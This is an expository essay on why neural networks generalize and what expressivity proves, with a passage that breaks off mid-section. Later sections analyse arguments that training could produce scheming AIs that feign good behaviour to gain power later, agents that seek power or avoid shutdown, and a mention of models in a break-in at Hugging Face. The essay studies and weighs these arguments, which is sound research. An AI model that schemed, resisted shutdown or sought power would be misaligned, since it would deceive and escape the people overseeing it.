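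Universality therefore can't explain why neural networks often do well on inputs they haven't seen. The essay *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* suggests that they do well because they match real-world targets, which tend to be smooth and to break down into smaller steps. Adding a long list of numbers, for example, only requires knowing how to add two numbers and repeating that step.

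Hutter shows that a network with as many hidden units as training examples can fit any set of examples exactly, including ones with random labels, so a good fit doesn't explain why a network does well on new inputs. According to *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, networks with slightly more parameters than examples do badly on new inputs, but much larger ones do better again because they can express simpler functions that fit the examples.

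A small experiment shows how little we can infer about a network's method from its fit to the training data. *Deep learning as program synthesis* describes a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Training used about 30% of the possible pairs. The network soon got all of those right but did no better than chance on the rest, as a lookup table would. Much later, its accuracy on the other pairs jumped to nearly perfect. A lookup table and the general method fit the training pairs equally well, and the same network could express both.

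Hutter also describes a universal approximator with a single adjustable number. Its activation function is a curve made by placing every polynomial with rational coefficients one after another along a line and joining them smoothly. One hidden unit can then approximate any continuous function between 0 and 1 by shifting to the matching stretch of the curve. But neighboring stretches are unrelated, so gradient descent, which moves in small steps, would have to pass through many bad approximations to reach a good one, with nothing along the way to indicate the direction.

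### Two arguments from one theorem

Arguments about alignment can use the expressivity of neural networks either to alarm or to reassure. The alarming argument is that a network can represent a deceptive planner, which behaves well during training in order to pursue some other goal later, so training may produce one. The reassuring argument is that weights for an aligned system exist, so training can reach them if the feedback is good enough. Both are outlines, because the writers discussed below state only parts of them.

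The alarming argument depends on what "may" means. If it means only that nobody has shown a deceptive planner to be impossible, the argument works but gives no reason to expect one. If it means that the chance is high enough to worry about, the theorem doesn't show this, because it applies equally to a network that answers every question about taxes with a limerick. "Can reach" is ambiguous in the same way.

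*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) is the best-known source for the worry about learned planners. It claims that a neural network could run a planning algorithm, predicting the outcomes of possible plans and searching for those that lead to a desired result. Its example is TreeQN, a network that searches a tree of possible futures. Engineers designed TreeQN to do this, but the paper suggests that a "sufficiently expressive approximator" might learn something similar. It doesn't infer from this that training is likely to produce dangerous planners, and it separately analyzes how the task and the training procedure affect that likelihood.

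*Inner Alignment*, Harth's beginner's guide to that paper, originally relied on the theorem. Harth wrote that since neural networks are universal function approximators, some of them will implement search algorithms. A reader objected that a big enough lookup table can approximate the same function without searching. Harth agreed, added that the proof Harth knew also used brute force, and rewrote the passage.

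The network for squares shows that the reader was right about the inference. A universal approximation theorem guarantees certain outputs, but not the process that produces them. The conclusion is still true, because TreeQN is a network that searches. Sutherland also cites a theorem that is more useful here. If a computer can compute a yes-or-no function of some bits in at most T steps, so can a network whose size grows in proportion to T². Such a network can be vastly smaller than a table of every input.

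Nobody quoted here makes the reassuring argument about alignment, but a similar step occurs in discussions of capabilities. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) write that the 1989 theorem gave mathematical assurance that networks could represent any continuous function, and they call ChatGPT "the definitive proof of that potential". ChatGPT is evidence that training on large amounts of text works, but the theorem would be just as true if training had failed.

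The reassuring argument has a gap even when feedback is perfect. A commenter on *Inner Alignment* pointed out that a model with the wrong inductive biases can still end up badly misaligned. For example, the video-game agent that learned to run to the right received accurate feedback throughout training.

### Parity is easy to build and hard to learn

Parity is the standard example of a function that a transformer can express but doesn't learn. Parity here means whether the whole string, rather than certain positions, contains an odd number of ones.

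A transformer processes all positions of its input in parallel. In each layer, attention lets a position take a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small feedforward network then processes the result. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) explains that if certain attention weights are zero, the average is uniform and gives the fraction of positions that meet some condition.

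Uniform attention followed by a feedforward network can compute whether a five-bit string has an odd number of ones. For the string 10110, attention gives 0.6, the fraction of ones. The feedforward network has five threshold units, which switch on at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and have output weights of +1, −1, +1, −1 and +1. A fraction of 0.6 switches on the first three, so the output is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which means the number of ones is odd. With four ones, the fraction is 0.8 and the output is 0, which means the number is even. This is the staircase from the approximation proof, except that its steps go both up and down.

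A string of 1,000 bits would require 1,000 thresholds spaced 0.001 apart, so this construction needs a new network for each length. More elaborate constructions handle every length with one transformer. They use layer normalization, a standard operation that rescales the numbers inside the network and can turn a tiny difference into a large one.

Altabaa and colleagues trained five four-layer transformers on eight-bit strings. There are only 256 such strings, so a table with 256 entries would have solved the task. After training on 65,536 examples, the networks got between 49.7% and 59.1% of their own training examples right, where guessing would get about half. The networks were easily large enough to represent the answer, but training didn't find it.

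### Why transformers avoid sensitive functions

The sensitivity of a string is the number of its bits that would change the answer if flipped alone. For parity, any flip changes the answer, so every five-bit string has sensitivity 5. For majority, where the answer is whether more than half the bits are ones, 12 of the 32 five-bit strings have sensitivity 0 and the other 20 have sensitivity 3.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, prove that a transformer with random weights has, with probability 1, strings of sensitivity 0 at every sufficiently large length, provided that its answers must clear a fixed margin of confidence. Flipping any single bit of such a string leaves the output unchanged. Parity has no such strings, because flipping any bit changes the parity. The weights that compute parity at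 all lengths therefore have zero volume in weight space, as a line has zero area in a plane, so random initialization has zero probability of landing on them.

This bias is a property of transformers and doesn't just reflect which functions are common. If a coin toss decided the answer for each long string, the chance that no string had sensitivity 0 would be about 37%.

Training can reach a setting even if it has zero volume. A random weight will almost never be exactly 3, but in the earlier one-weight example, gradient descent moved straight toward that value. Kövér and colleagues call functions like parity "provably unlearnable", but their theorem covers only random weights. For trained networks, they rely on experiments and on an analogy between training and Bayesian updating, which they acknowledge is inexact.

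The experiments do support them. Under four ways of choosing the initial weights, random transformers had sensitivities heavily skewed toward zero, and the skew persisted after training. Transformers trained on majority reached the right sensitivity pattern, but those trained on parity never did. Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin had earlier proposed that if a function reacts to every small change in its input, a network that computes it also reacts strongly to small changes in its weights. Good weight settings are then narrow pits in the loss, with little around them to guide gradient descent.

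The theorem also applies to the function that outputs the first bit of a string, because every string then has sensitivity 1 and none has sensitivity 0. The theorem only takes effect beyond some unspecified length, so it doesn't contradict the finding by Kövér and colleagues that transformers learn this function reliably at moderate lengths. For a transformer with 4 layers and a width of 256, it implies that about N^26.9 strings of length N have sensitivity 0. That is more than the total number of strings until N reaches about 207, so the theorem can't take effect before then, and it may take effect only at much greater lengths.

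### Writing out the steps

A model that writes down intermediate results can compute parity one step at a time. For 10110 it can write 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, where each digit is the parity so far. Each new digit depends only on the last one it wrote and the next one in the string. A forward pass, which is one run through the network's layers, produces one token, and the written digits carry the result from one pass to the next.

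With enough written steps, a transformer can in theory carry out any computation. This is another existence theorem, and it doesn't show that training will teach a model to write useful steps, though training evidently has done so for parity. Altabaa and colleagues tested five pretrained language models without reasoning, and none could solve parity at 128 bits. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5 solved parity and most of their other tasks at that size. The exceptions were binary addition, one retrieval task and bracket matching, where the required answer format probably caused the failure.

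### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

In their main experiment, Altabaa and colleagues tested which theories of transformers predict what real transformers learn. They worked out whether each of seven theories implies that a given task is easy or hard, and proved new results where the literature had gaps. The 19 tasks included majority, parity, looking up an item by its position, adding binary numbers, matching brackets and finding paths in graphs.

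They then ran three kinds of test. In the first, they trained small transformers on up to 65,536 examples and tested them on new inputs of the same length, up to 256. In the second, they trained transformers on inputs of length 8 to 32 and tested them on lengths up to 256, using 27 combinations of model size and position encoding. In the third, they tested the pretrained language models without reasoning. A model passed a task if it got at least 90% of the way from chance to perfect accuracy, and for most tasks they counted the best model or training run.

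The table shows how many predictions were correct. The bottom row, which follows from their outcomes, is the score for calling every task hard.

| Theory | How it models a transformer | Same length | Longer inputs | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each attention head looks at exactly one position | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC⁰ | Shallow circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
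| TC⁰ | The same, plus gates that compare a weighted sum with a threshold | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | Programs that count earlier positions meeting a condition | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| MPC | Many computers exchanging short messages | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| BAPO | A limit on information passing from earlier to later text | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | Functions are hard if most single-bit changes matter | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
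| None | Every task is hard | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

C-RASP did best among the theories with predictions for every task, and it clearly beat the bottom row for small transformers. For pretrained language models, calling every task hard would have beaten all seven theories. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that a theory of language models has to take account of their data and training as well as their architecture. The Majority task supports this conclusion, because small transformers learned it and generalized to lengths they hadn't trained on, while the much larger language models failed it at 128 bits.

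Predictions that a task is easy were the least reliable. TC⁰ implies that 17 of the tasks are easy, but small transformers learned only 8 of them at the same length. TC⁰ circuits are an upper bound on what transformers can do, so "easy" only means that the theory doesn't rule the task out.

C-RASP is more informative because its programs can be converted into working transformers, but training may not find them. A short counting program can check whether brackets of a single type are balanced at any length, but in the test on longer inputs, only one of 135 training runs found a solution that worked up to length 256.

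A correct prediction that a task is hard can also have the wrong explanation. The star-free, AC⁰ and C-RASP analyses all imply that parity is hard because their models of a transformer can't express it. But the small transformers failed on eight-bit strings, where they can express parity. In another task, networks had to say whether a graph contained a given connection. The same architecture failed when the feedback covered only the final answer, but could learn the task when the feedback covered every connection.

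### What a proof about one pass leaves open

Proofs that transformers can't do some task usually concern a single forward pass, so the limit may not apply to an AI system built on one. This matters when the task is dangerous and the proof is offered as reassurance. A deployed system makes many passes, writes notes to itself, and may be able to run code. With code execution, a system that can't compute parity in one pass can write a one-line program to count the ones.

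The proofs also depend on simplifications. If each attention head looked at only one position, as some theories assume, transformers couldn't compute majority because they couldn't add up evidence from the whole string. Real attention averages over positions, and small transformers learned majority easily.

Kövér and colleagues' own paper contains a more drastic example. Layer normalization divides numbers by a measure of their spread, and a small added constant prevents division by zero. They prove that with this constant, a transformer can't keep a fixed margin of confidence on any function whose output ever changes, once inputs are long enough. Applied directly to deployed systems, this result would imply that language models can't tell one long document from another.

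Even for a single pass, an argument that a task is hard to learn can be wrong because it assumes the wrong kind of solution. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) had transformers memorize a large graph with many separate paths leading out from a center. Given the far end of a path, the model had to write out the route from the center. Its training included every connection in the graph, but none of the complete paths in the test.

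If the model stores the graph's links in a lookup table, choosing the right first step requires chaining together as many lookups as the path has links. Without feedback on the intermediate lookups, learning to do this should take time that grows exponentially with the length of the path. Yet the models succeeded on massive graphs. They had stored the points as positions in a kind of map, where the distance between two points reflects the number of links between them, so they could find the right branch by its direction. A lookup table would have fit the memorized links just as well. Noroozizadeh and colleagues show that the usual explanations, such as limited capacity or the training objective, don't account for why training produced the map instead.

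### What expressivity results establish

If no setting of the weights computes a function, no training procedure will find one that does. On this basis, one of the theorems described earlier correctly ruled out success in 510 training runs in advance. Such a result is also useful for safety if its assumptions match the deployed system, including any notes and tools the system can use.

A construction refutes claims of impossibility. TreeQN is a neural network that plans, which disproves the claim that neural networks only match patterns and could never plan. The construction doesn't show how often ordinary training produces planners. That depends on which solutions training tends to find among those that fit the data.

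Expressivity results can also help engineers compare designs. Altabaa and colleagues prove that for one family of retrieval tasks, a single ordinary attention head needs a width that grows in proportion to the size of the key it has to match, while a transformer limited to uniform averages needs one that grows exponentially. The gap also appeared when they trained both kinds of network on these tasks.

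## From many possible goals to likely goals

Many goals can fit the same training data, and usually only a few of them are what the developers intended. People often conclude that training will probably produce a goal nobody intended. But the premises only describe a set of goals, so the argument also needs a probability measure, which gives the chance that training produces each goal in the set.

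Suppose 100 goals fit the training data perfectly and one of them is the intended goal. If training is equally likely to produce any of them, the chance of an unintended goal is 99%. If training is 1,000 times as likely to produce the intended goal as each of the others, the chance is about 9%.

The earlier video-game network with two weights shows how misleading it can be to count solutions. Any weights that add up to 1 fit its training data. Among the solutions with both weights between −999 and 1,000, only about one in 2,000 has both between 0 and 1, but gradient descent starting from weights of 0 and 0 always ends at one of those.

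### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the coin experiment with full-sized networks in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent had to avoid enemies and obstacles in randomly generated levels. After the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided them competently but generally ran on to the end of the level. They call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one that training rewarded.

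An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. In the replication *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that cycled through three rightward moves, without input from the level, got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably when its position was random in just 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level learned to find them anywhere. Training moved the agents in the 2% experiment away from always running right, even though that policy would have lost very little reward. An agent that hit the coin by accident in 55% of the random levels and never failed in the others would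 still have collected about 99% of the coins.

Other goals were harder to correct. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. When they placed the cheese randomly near the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large area. In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned rewards only for opening them. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although it had no use for the extras.

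In one experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training data fit "go to yellow things" and "go to lines" equally well, so counting these two goals would give even odds. The strong preference for color must have come from the inductive bias of the network and its training.

### Counting schemers

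*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) discusses a counting argument about a more dangerous kind of system. Carlsmith calls an AI a schemer if it does well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. The argument assumes that the AI pursues goals, understands that it is in training, and would gain power by scheming. For an AI rewarded in training for collecting gold coins, the argument runs as follows.

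1. An AI that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to do well. It must want gold coins, or reward itself, or something that closely tracks gold coins.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips, making staples or spreading happiness, because collecting coins now will help it pursue that goal later.
3. There are therefore more possible schemers that do well in training than possible non-schemers that do.
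4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Varying the coin's position wouldn't expose a schemer, because it would collect the coin wherever the coin was.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and has several reservations about it. The set of possible goals seems to be infinite, so the argument needs a measure rather than a count. Counting also doesn't account for how strongly training selects among goals. People build working cars even though almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car. Even if there were 2^100 schemer-like goals for every non-schemer-like goal, 100 steps of training could cancel that ratio if each step halved the remaining possibilities. A large training run might have more than a million steps.

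Training might also favor one whole class of models over another. If Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, counting those restaurants gives a 91% chance that he ate Chinese food. But if he prefers Mexican food, he may well have eaten that instead.

Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless someone explains why training would avoid it. Carlsmith admits that this argument is unprincipled, and worries that it may seem convincing mainly because people who discuss AI risk take scheming so seriously.

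Overall, Carlsmith estimates a 25% chance of scheming if developers use ordinary methods and long real-world tasks to train a coherently goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans. This estimate also accounts for reasons to doubt scheming. A schemer has to do extra reasoning, which could lower its performance, and before a model understands its situation, training penalizes long-term goals whenever they reduce its reward.

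### The same argument about addition

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalize. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems, and a function that fits the examples can give any of the 19,999 possible sums as its answer to each of the other 99,999,008. A function picked at random from these would get only about 5,000 of those problems right. By the logic of the counting argument, the network should have memorized its examples and failed on everything else, but it generalized.

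Networks generalize even though they could fit their training examples and fail on new ones. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do this, and these networks did no better than chance on new data. In one experiment, many such networks were close to the one that ordinary training found, which was 98.5% accurate on new data. Wider networks can represent even more functions that generalize badly, yet they usually generalize better.

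Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, under which we give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favor any of them. The probabilities then depend on how we describe the possibilities. They cite, for example, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's cube factory. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. What is the chance that the next cube has a side of 1 cm or less?

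| Quantity we are indifferent about | Possible values | Values for a side of 1 cm or less | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a side | 0 to 2 cm | 0 to 1 cm | 1/2 |
| Area of a face | 0 to 4 cm² | 0 to 1 cm² | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 8 cm³ | 0 to 1 cm³ | 1/8 |

Every row describes the same cubes. We could settle the matter by finding out how the factory works, but not by reflecting on our ignorance. Scheming raises the same problem. Schemers may get nearly all the probability if we give equal probability to each individual goal, but they get half if we give equal probability to "schemer" and "not a schemer".

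The philosopher Michael Huemer would apply the principle of indifference only to whatever explains the other quantities. For example, if a machine in the factory sets the length of the sides, we should be indifferent about length. This restriction would save the counting argument only if an AI's goal explained the rest of its behavior, as it would if the AI had a separate slot for its goal and the rest of the system served whatever was in the slot. Belrose and Pope doubt that training will produce such a design, because staying ready to pursue any possible goal takes a lot of resources.

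### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who has made counting arguments about scheming, replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Many different programs or weight settings can compute the same function, and training finds a function more easily when more of them compute it. If we count programs instead of functions, we no longer predict that networks will memorize.

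Suppose a program is a string of 200 bits and has to fit ten points that lie on a line. A program that computes the line might need 20 particular bits to specify the slope, the intercept and how to use them, which leaves 180 bits that can be anything. A program that looks up its answers in a table has to store all ten points, which takes 80 particular bits at 8 bits per point. That leaves at most 120 free bits, even though its answers for other points can be anything. Programs that compute the line therefore outnumber lookup tables by at least 2^60, or about a billion billion, to one.

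Steven Byrnes applied similar reasoning to scheming in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay. He reasoned that a program for a helpful AI has to specify the goal of helpfulness, while a program for a schemer can get its goal from whatever random bits happen to be in the right place, because almost any goal will lead a schemer to behave well in training.

This argument depends on quantities that nobody has measured. If specifying the intended goal takes 50 bits and the additional machinery for scheming takes 30, schemers outnumber helpful AIs by about a million to one. If the machinery takes 70, helpful AIs outnumber schemers by the same ratio. Byrnes thinks the machinery adds few bits, because a powerful AI would need the ability to plan and deceive anyway. Carlsmith thinks leaving the goal to chance saves few bits. Both kinds of AI need concepts such as honesty and human values to do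 their work, so a helpful AI's goal only has to point to a concept it already has. The count also leaves out the time a schemer has to spend working out when to play along.

Another commenter used the coin experiment against the counting argument, pointing out that the agents learned to pursue the coin even though an astronomical number of strange policies would do well on training levels with a few randomly placed coins and then ignore coins elsewhere. Byrnes answered that these agents were far too simple to scheme, so most goals would have made them do badly in training, whereas an AI that can scheme could do well with any goal. He agreed that if we have other reasons to rule out scheming, counting arguments provide negligible evidence that AI will be catastrophic.

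Hubinger would be happy to count the weight settings of real networks but says we don't understand them well enough to do so effectively. The corrected argument is therefore only an outline, and we don't yet know which conclusion it supports.

### What to conclude without a measure

Carlsmith replied to Belrose and Pope that we can't infer much about schemers from a counting argument's wrong prediction about memorization. Suppose Bob's town has 1,000 movie theaters, 100 golf courses and an escape room, and we learn that Bob played golf last week. Counting the venues would have misled us about what he did, but we have learned almost nothing about where he likes to eat. To draw a conclusion about scheming, we would have to know which properties training favors among networks that generalize, and whether schemers have them. If training favors simplicity, for example, it might favor schemers,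 because their goals can be simpler.

Belrose and Pope offer some evidence of this kind. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behavior dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. Sensitivity experiments by Kövér and colleagues support the general claim. But a schemer that waits for a single clear sign might be less like parity than like the function that outputs the first bit of a string, which transformers learn reliably.

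Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their objection defeats the strict counting argument, but it doesn't justify such a low figure. Rejecting the principle of indifference removes one reason to think scheming is likely without giving a reason to think it is unlikely. An estimate of 0.1% requires strong evidence that training avoids schemers, and their evidence is weaker than that. It is reasonable to investigate scheming because of the hazy counting argument, but the argument is a poor basis for estimating how likely scheming is.

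### A dead end and a branch with two endings

Another way to argue is to count reward functions and work out what most of them would lead an agent to do. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the best-known results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

Suppose an agent can go left to a dead end, such as being shut down, or right to a corridor with two rooms, either of which it can stay in forever. Each of the three endings has a reward drawn independently from the same distribution, and the agent cares only about where it ends up. Each ending is equally likely to be the best, so the best one is on the right two-thirds of the time. With 99 rooms on the right, the best ending would be there 99% of the time.

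Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many reward functions. If the rewards in the example are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the dead end is worth 1/2 on average. The corridor is worth 2/3 because the agent can choose the better room, so going right counts as seeking power.

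The rewards don't have to be independent. Any three different rewards, such as 5, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the endings in six ways, and the largest is on the right in four of them. The general theorems apply when the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other. For every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements then favor the larger side as favor the smaller, which is what "most reward functions" means in these theorems. In a similar toy example, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the lower bound on the proportion of rearrangements that favor avoiding the dead end from one-half to three-quarters. It also suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

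The theorems assume that the agent follows an optimal policy in a finite, fully observable world, and that rewards depend only on the state. The results about avoiding shutdown also assume that the agent cares about its long-run average reward. If the agent at the fork cared only about its next step, it would compare the dead end with the corridor itself, and the two would be equally likely to have the higher reward. If rewards could depend on actions, every policy would be optimal for some reward function, as with Nora's drinks.

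The word "most" again refers to a count, not a probability. Turner and colleagues point out that they treat all rearrangements equally, although some may be more likely than others. Developers usually try to choose a good reward function. If they give the highest reward to shutting down after finishing the task, it doesn't matter that most rearrangements would have favored staying on. Turner and colleagues add that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

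The count also depends on how finely we divide the endings. If we count shutting down with the light on and shutting down with the light off as two endings, each side of the fork has two endings and neither has an advantage. If we divide the two rooms in the same way, going right leads to four endings and has the advantage again.

### What reward does in training

Alexander Turner, the 2019 paper's lead author, later became a critic of such arguments. In 2024, Turner described both power-seeking papers as irrelevant counting arguments and regretted spending thousands of hours on the theorems. Turner thought a mistaken picture of reinforcement learning had made the work seem more relevant than it was.

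In that picture, reinforcement learning produces agents that try to get as much reward as possible. Turner argues that reward is not the optimization target, because in most modern methods it mainly controls how much training changes the network. Suppose an agent is equally likely to go left or right. It goes right and receives a reward. In a simple version of one standard algorithm, with a step size of 0.1, a reward of 10 raises the probability of going right next time to 73%, while a reward of 1 raises it to 52%. More advanced algorithms use the difference between the reward and the expected reward. Neither kind of algorithm requires the agent to know about the reward or want it.

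The coin experiment fits this account. Rewards for reaching the coin strengthened whatever in the network had led the agent to run right, and the agent ended up pursuing neither the reward nor the coin. The power-seeking theorems instead concern a policy that is optimal for the reward function in every situation. Such a policy would have gone to the coin wherever it was.

A trained AI might still want reward. Turner accepts that people often care about something close to the reward signals in their own brains, which is some evidence that AI systems could do the same. Carlsmith also includes reward-seekers among the models that training might produce. But this would be only one possible result of training, and the definition of reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee it.

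Turner's criticism of arguments for scheming is about models trained to predict text and then lightly adjusted using human feedback. It doesn't cover systems deliberately trained to act autonomously, which Turner also worries about. Hubinger likewise thinks scheming is unlikely to result from text prediction alone and is more concerned about later training. Their disagreement therefore matters less in practice now that developers also use reinforcement learning to train models to complete tasks. The break-in at Hugging Face provides evidence about recent models' behavior that doesn't depend on counting reward functions, but it doesn't show that the models had a general goal of gaining power.

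### When power-seeking is predictable

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe requires a strong version of instrumental convergence, the claim that things such as power are useful for a wide range of goals. In Thorstad's view, neither the theorems nor the leading informal argument establishes that version, and defenders of the claim have supported only weaker ones.

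Results from Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase immediately, because breaking it would reduce the robot's options. Leaving the vase alone therefore counts as seeking power in their sense, but it is very different from taking control away from humanity. They conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

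Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence without relying on reinforcement learning. Tarsney considers an expected utility maximizer with random goals. "Random" here means that swapping the utilities of any outcomes gives an equally likely utility function, that no utility function is ruled out in advance, and that the agent is not indifferent to everything. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes.

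If one option gives the agent every lottery that another does, plus some others, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If an option expands what the agent can do in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that for some pairs of options, we can't say which one a random agent is more likely to choose without knowing more about its goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent eliminate any one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. The table shows the highest expected utility that two kinds of agent can get from each option.

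| Agent's utilities | Eliminate one outcome | Raise one outcome to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for one outcome, 1 for the rest | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1 for one outcome, 0 for the rest | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent wants the power to prevent the one bad outcome if it is easy to please, or to promote the one good outcome if it is hard to please. Neither kind of power is greater for every agent, so we can't predict which option an agent will choose just from knowing that it will seek power.

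Instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting what an agent will do when the agent has a good chance of getting nearly absolute power, meaning that it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most expected utility maximizers would be tempted to seek such power, unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to pursue it. If AI systems instead live in a world like ours, where no individual can hope for anything close to absolute power, instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use in predicting their behavior.

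An AI can have power without taking it from anyone else. In Tarsney's example, friends are ordering pizza, and each would go along with whatever toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza and nobody loses anything. But when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one agent's power does limit another's. Tarsney leaves open when seeking power would also mean disempowering others.

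Tarsney also notes that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent AI seeks power would be more than enough reason to worry. But the results apply to agents whose goals are random in the sense described, and Tarsney doesn't argue that training will produce such agents. Treating all rearrangements of the utilities as equally likely is another use of the principle of indifference. That assumption may be reasonable for someone who knows nothing about an AI's goals, but developers know what they rewarded and can test what the AI does.

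## Matching a goal or an algorithm to the inside of a network

Behavior can fit a goal that plays no part in producing it, so researchers also look for goals inside AI systems. They can read and change every number in a neural network as it runs, but they still have to decide which pattern of numbers stands for which goal, belief or step of an algorithm. If there is no limit on how complicated this mapping can be, the inside of a network fits almost any algorithm, just as its behavior fits some utility function.

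### Beliefs and goals for every machine

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show that a system's behavior alone can establish little about its beliefs and goals. They imagine an observer who knows the system's full policy, including how it would respond to inputs it never receives. The observer may attribute to the system any beliefs about its surroundings, true or false, and the goal of making some event happen at least once, provided that no other policy would be more likely to achieve that goal in a world that matched those beliefs.

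Every deterministic policy is the only best policy for some combination of beliefs and goal. The proof assigns the system the belief that any departure from its actual behavior would permanently destroy its chance of success. For example, a thermostat that turns on the heating below 18 degrees counts as perfectly rational if it is assigned the belief that a single wrong click would do this. A policy that chooses at random can't be the only best one. In rock, paper, scissors against a random opponent, for instance, always playing rock does as well as playing at random.

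However, very different combinations of beliefs and goals can fit the same behavior, as with the mouse that might dislike cheese and mistake left for right.

Requiring the beliefs to respond sensibly to evidence doesn't rule out these attributions either. If an attribution fits a system now, an updated version will fit after the system receives new information. The update follows Bayes' rule but also assumes that the system has not yet succeeded. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at once and entering room X, where button A would bring a second success. Otherwise it enters room Y, which looks the same but where only button B brings success. Although the agent is probably in room X, it should press B, because one success is enough and its choice matters only in room Y.

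McGregor and colleagues call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for anyone hoping to recognize agents by a special feature of their behavior. They infer that treating a system as an agent is the observer's choice, and that several attributions may be equally permissible. They acknowledge that their framework can't show which attribution is better, and they doubt that the thermostat's kind of belief would ever usefully explain a real agent. They suspect that a better standard would have to include limits on an agent's memory and reasoning.

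### How to match a network to an algorithm

Looking inside a system provides more to check. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a task in which psychologists show children and chimpanzees two pairs of objects and ask whether both pairs have the same relation. The answer is "yes" for a pair of circles and a pair of stars, because the objects match in both pairs. It is also "yes" for a circle with a star and a smile with a frown, because the objects differ in both. One possible algorithm checks whether the objects in the first pair match, does the same for the second pair, and compares the two results.

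A small network can do this if we code each object as 0 or 1. Its first layer has two units for each pair, and both are 0 exactly when the objects match. Let a be the sum of the first pair's two units and b the sum of the second pair's, so each is 0 for a match and 1 for a difference. The network then computes

|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)

and replaces negative results with 0. An output of 0 means "yes". If only one pair differs, the output is 0.01, which means "no". If both differ, the formula gives −1.98, so the output is 0.

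To test whether the first two units play the role of the algorithm's first check, researchers run the network on two inputs. The first input has two matching circles and two different faces, so the answer is "no". In the second input, the first pair is a circle and a star. The researchers copy the activity of those two units from the second run into the first. In the algorithm, both checks would now come out as "different", so the answer should change to "yes". In the network, a and b are now both 1, and the answer changes to "yes". The share of such swaps in which the network gives the algorithm's answer is the interchange intervention accuracy. If it is 100%, researchers call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network.

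Trained networks usually spread information over many units. If the sum of two units' activity records one check and the difference records the other, neither unit alone records either. Researchers therefore apply a reversible function, called an alignment map, to the activity, swap part of the result, and then reverse the function. Geiger and colleagues describe a trained network in which no groups of individual units matched the algorithm, but parts of the rotated activity did. Gradient descent adjusts the map until the swaps give the answers the algorithm predicts, so a good score on those swaps is partly a result of fitting the map to them.

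### With a free enough map, any algorithm fits

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect match exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions.

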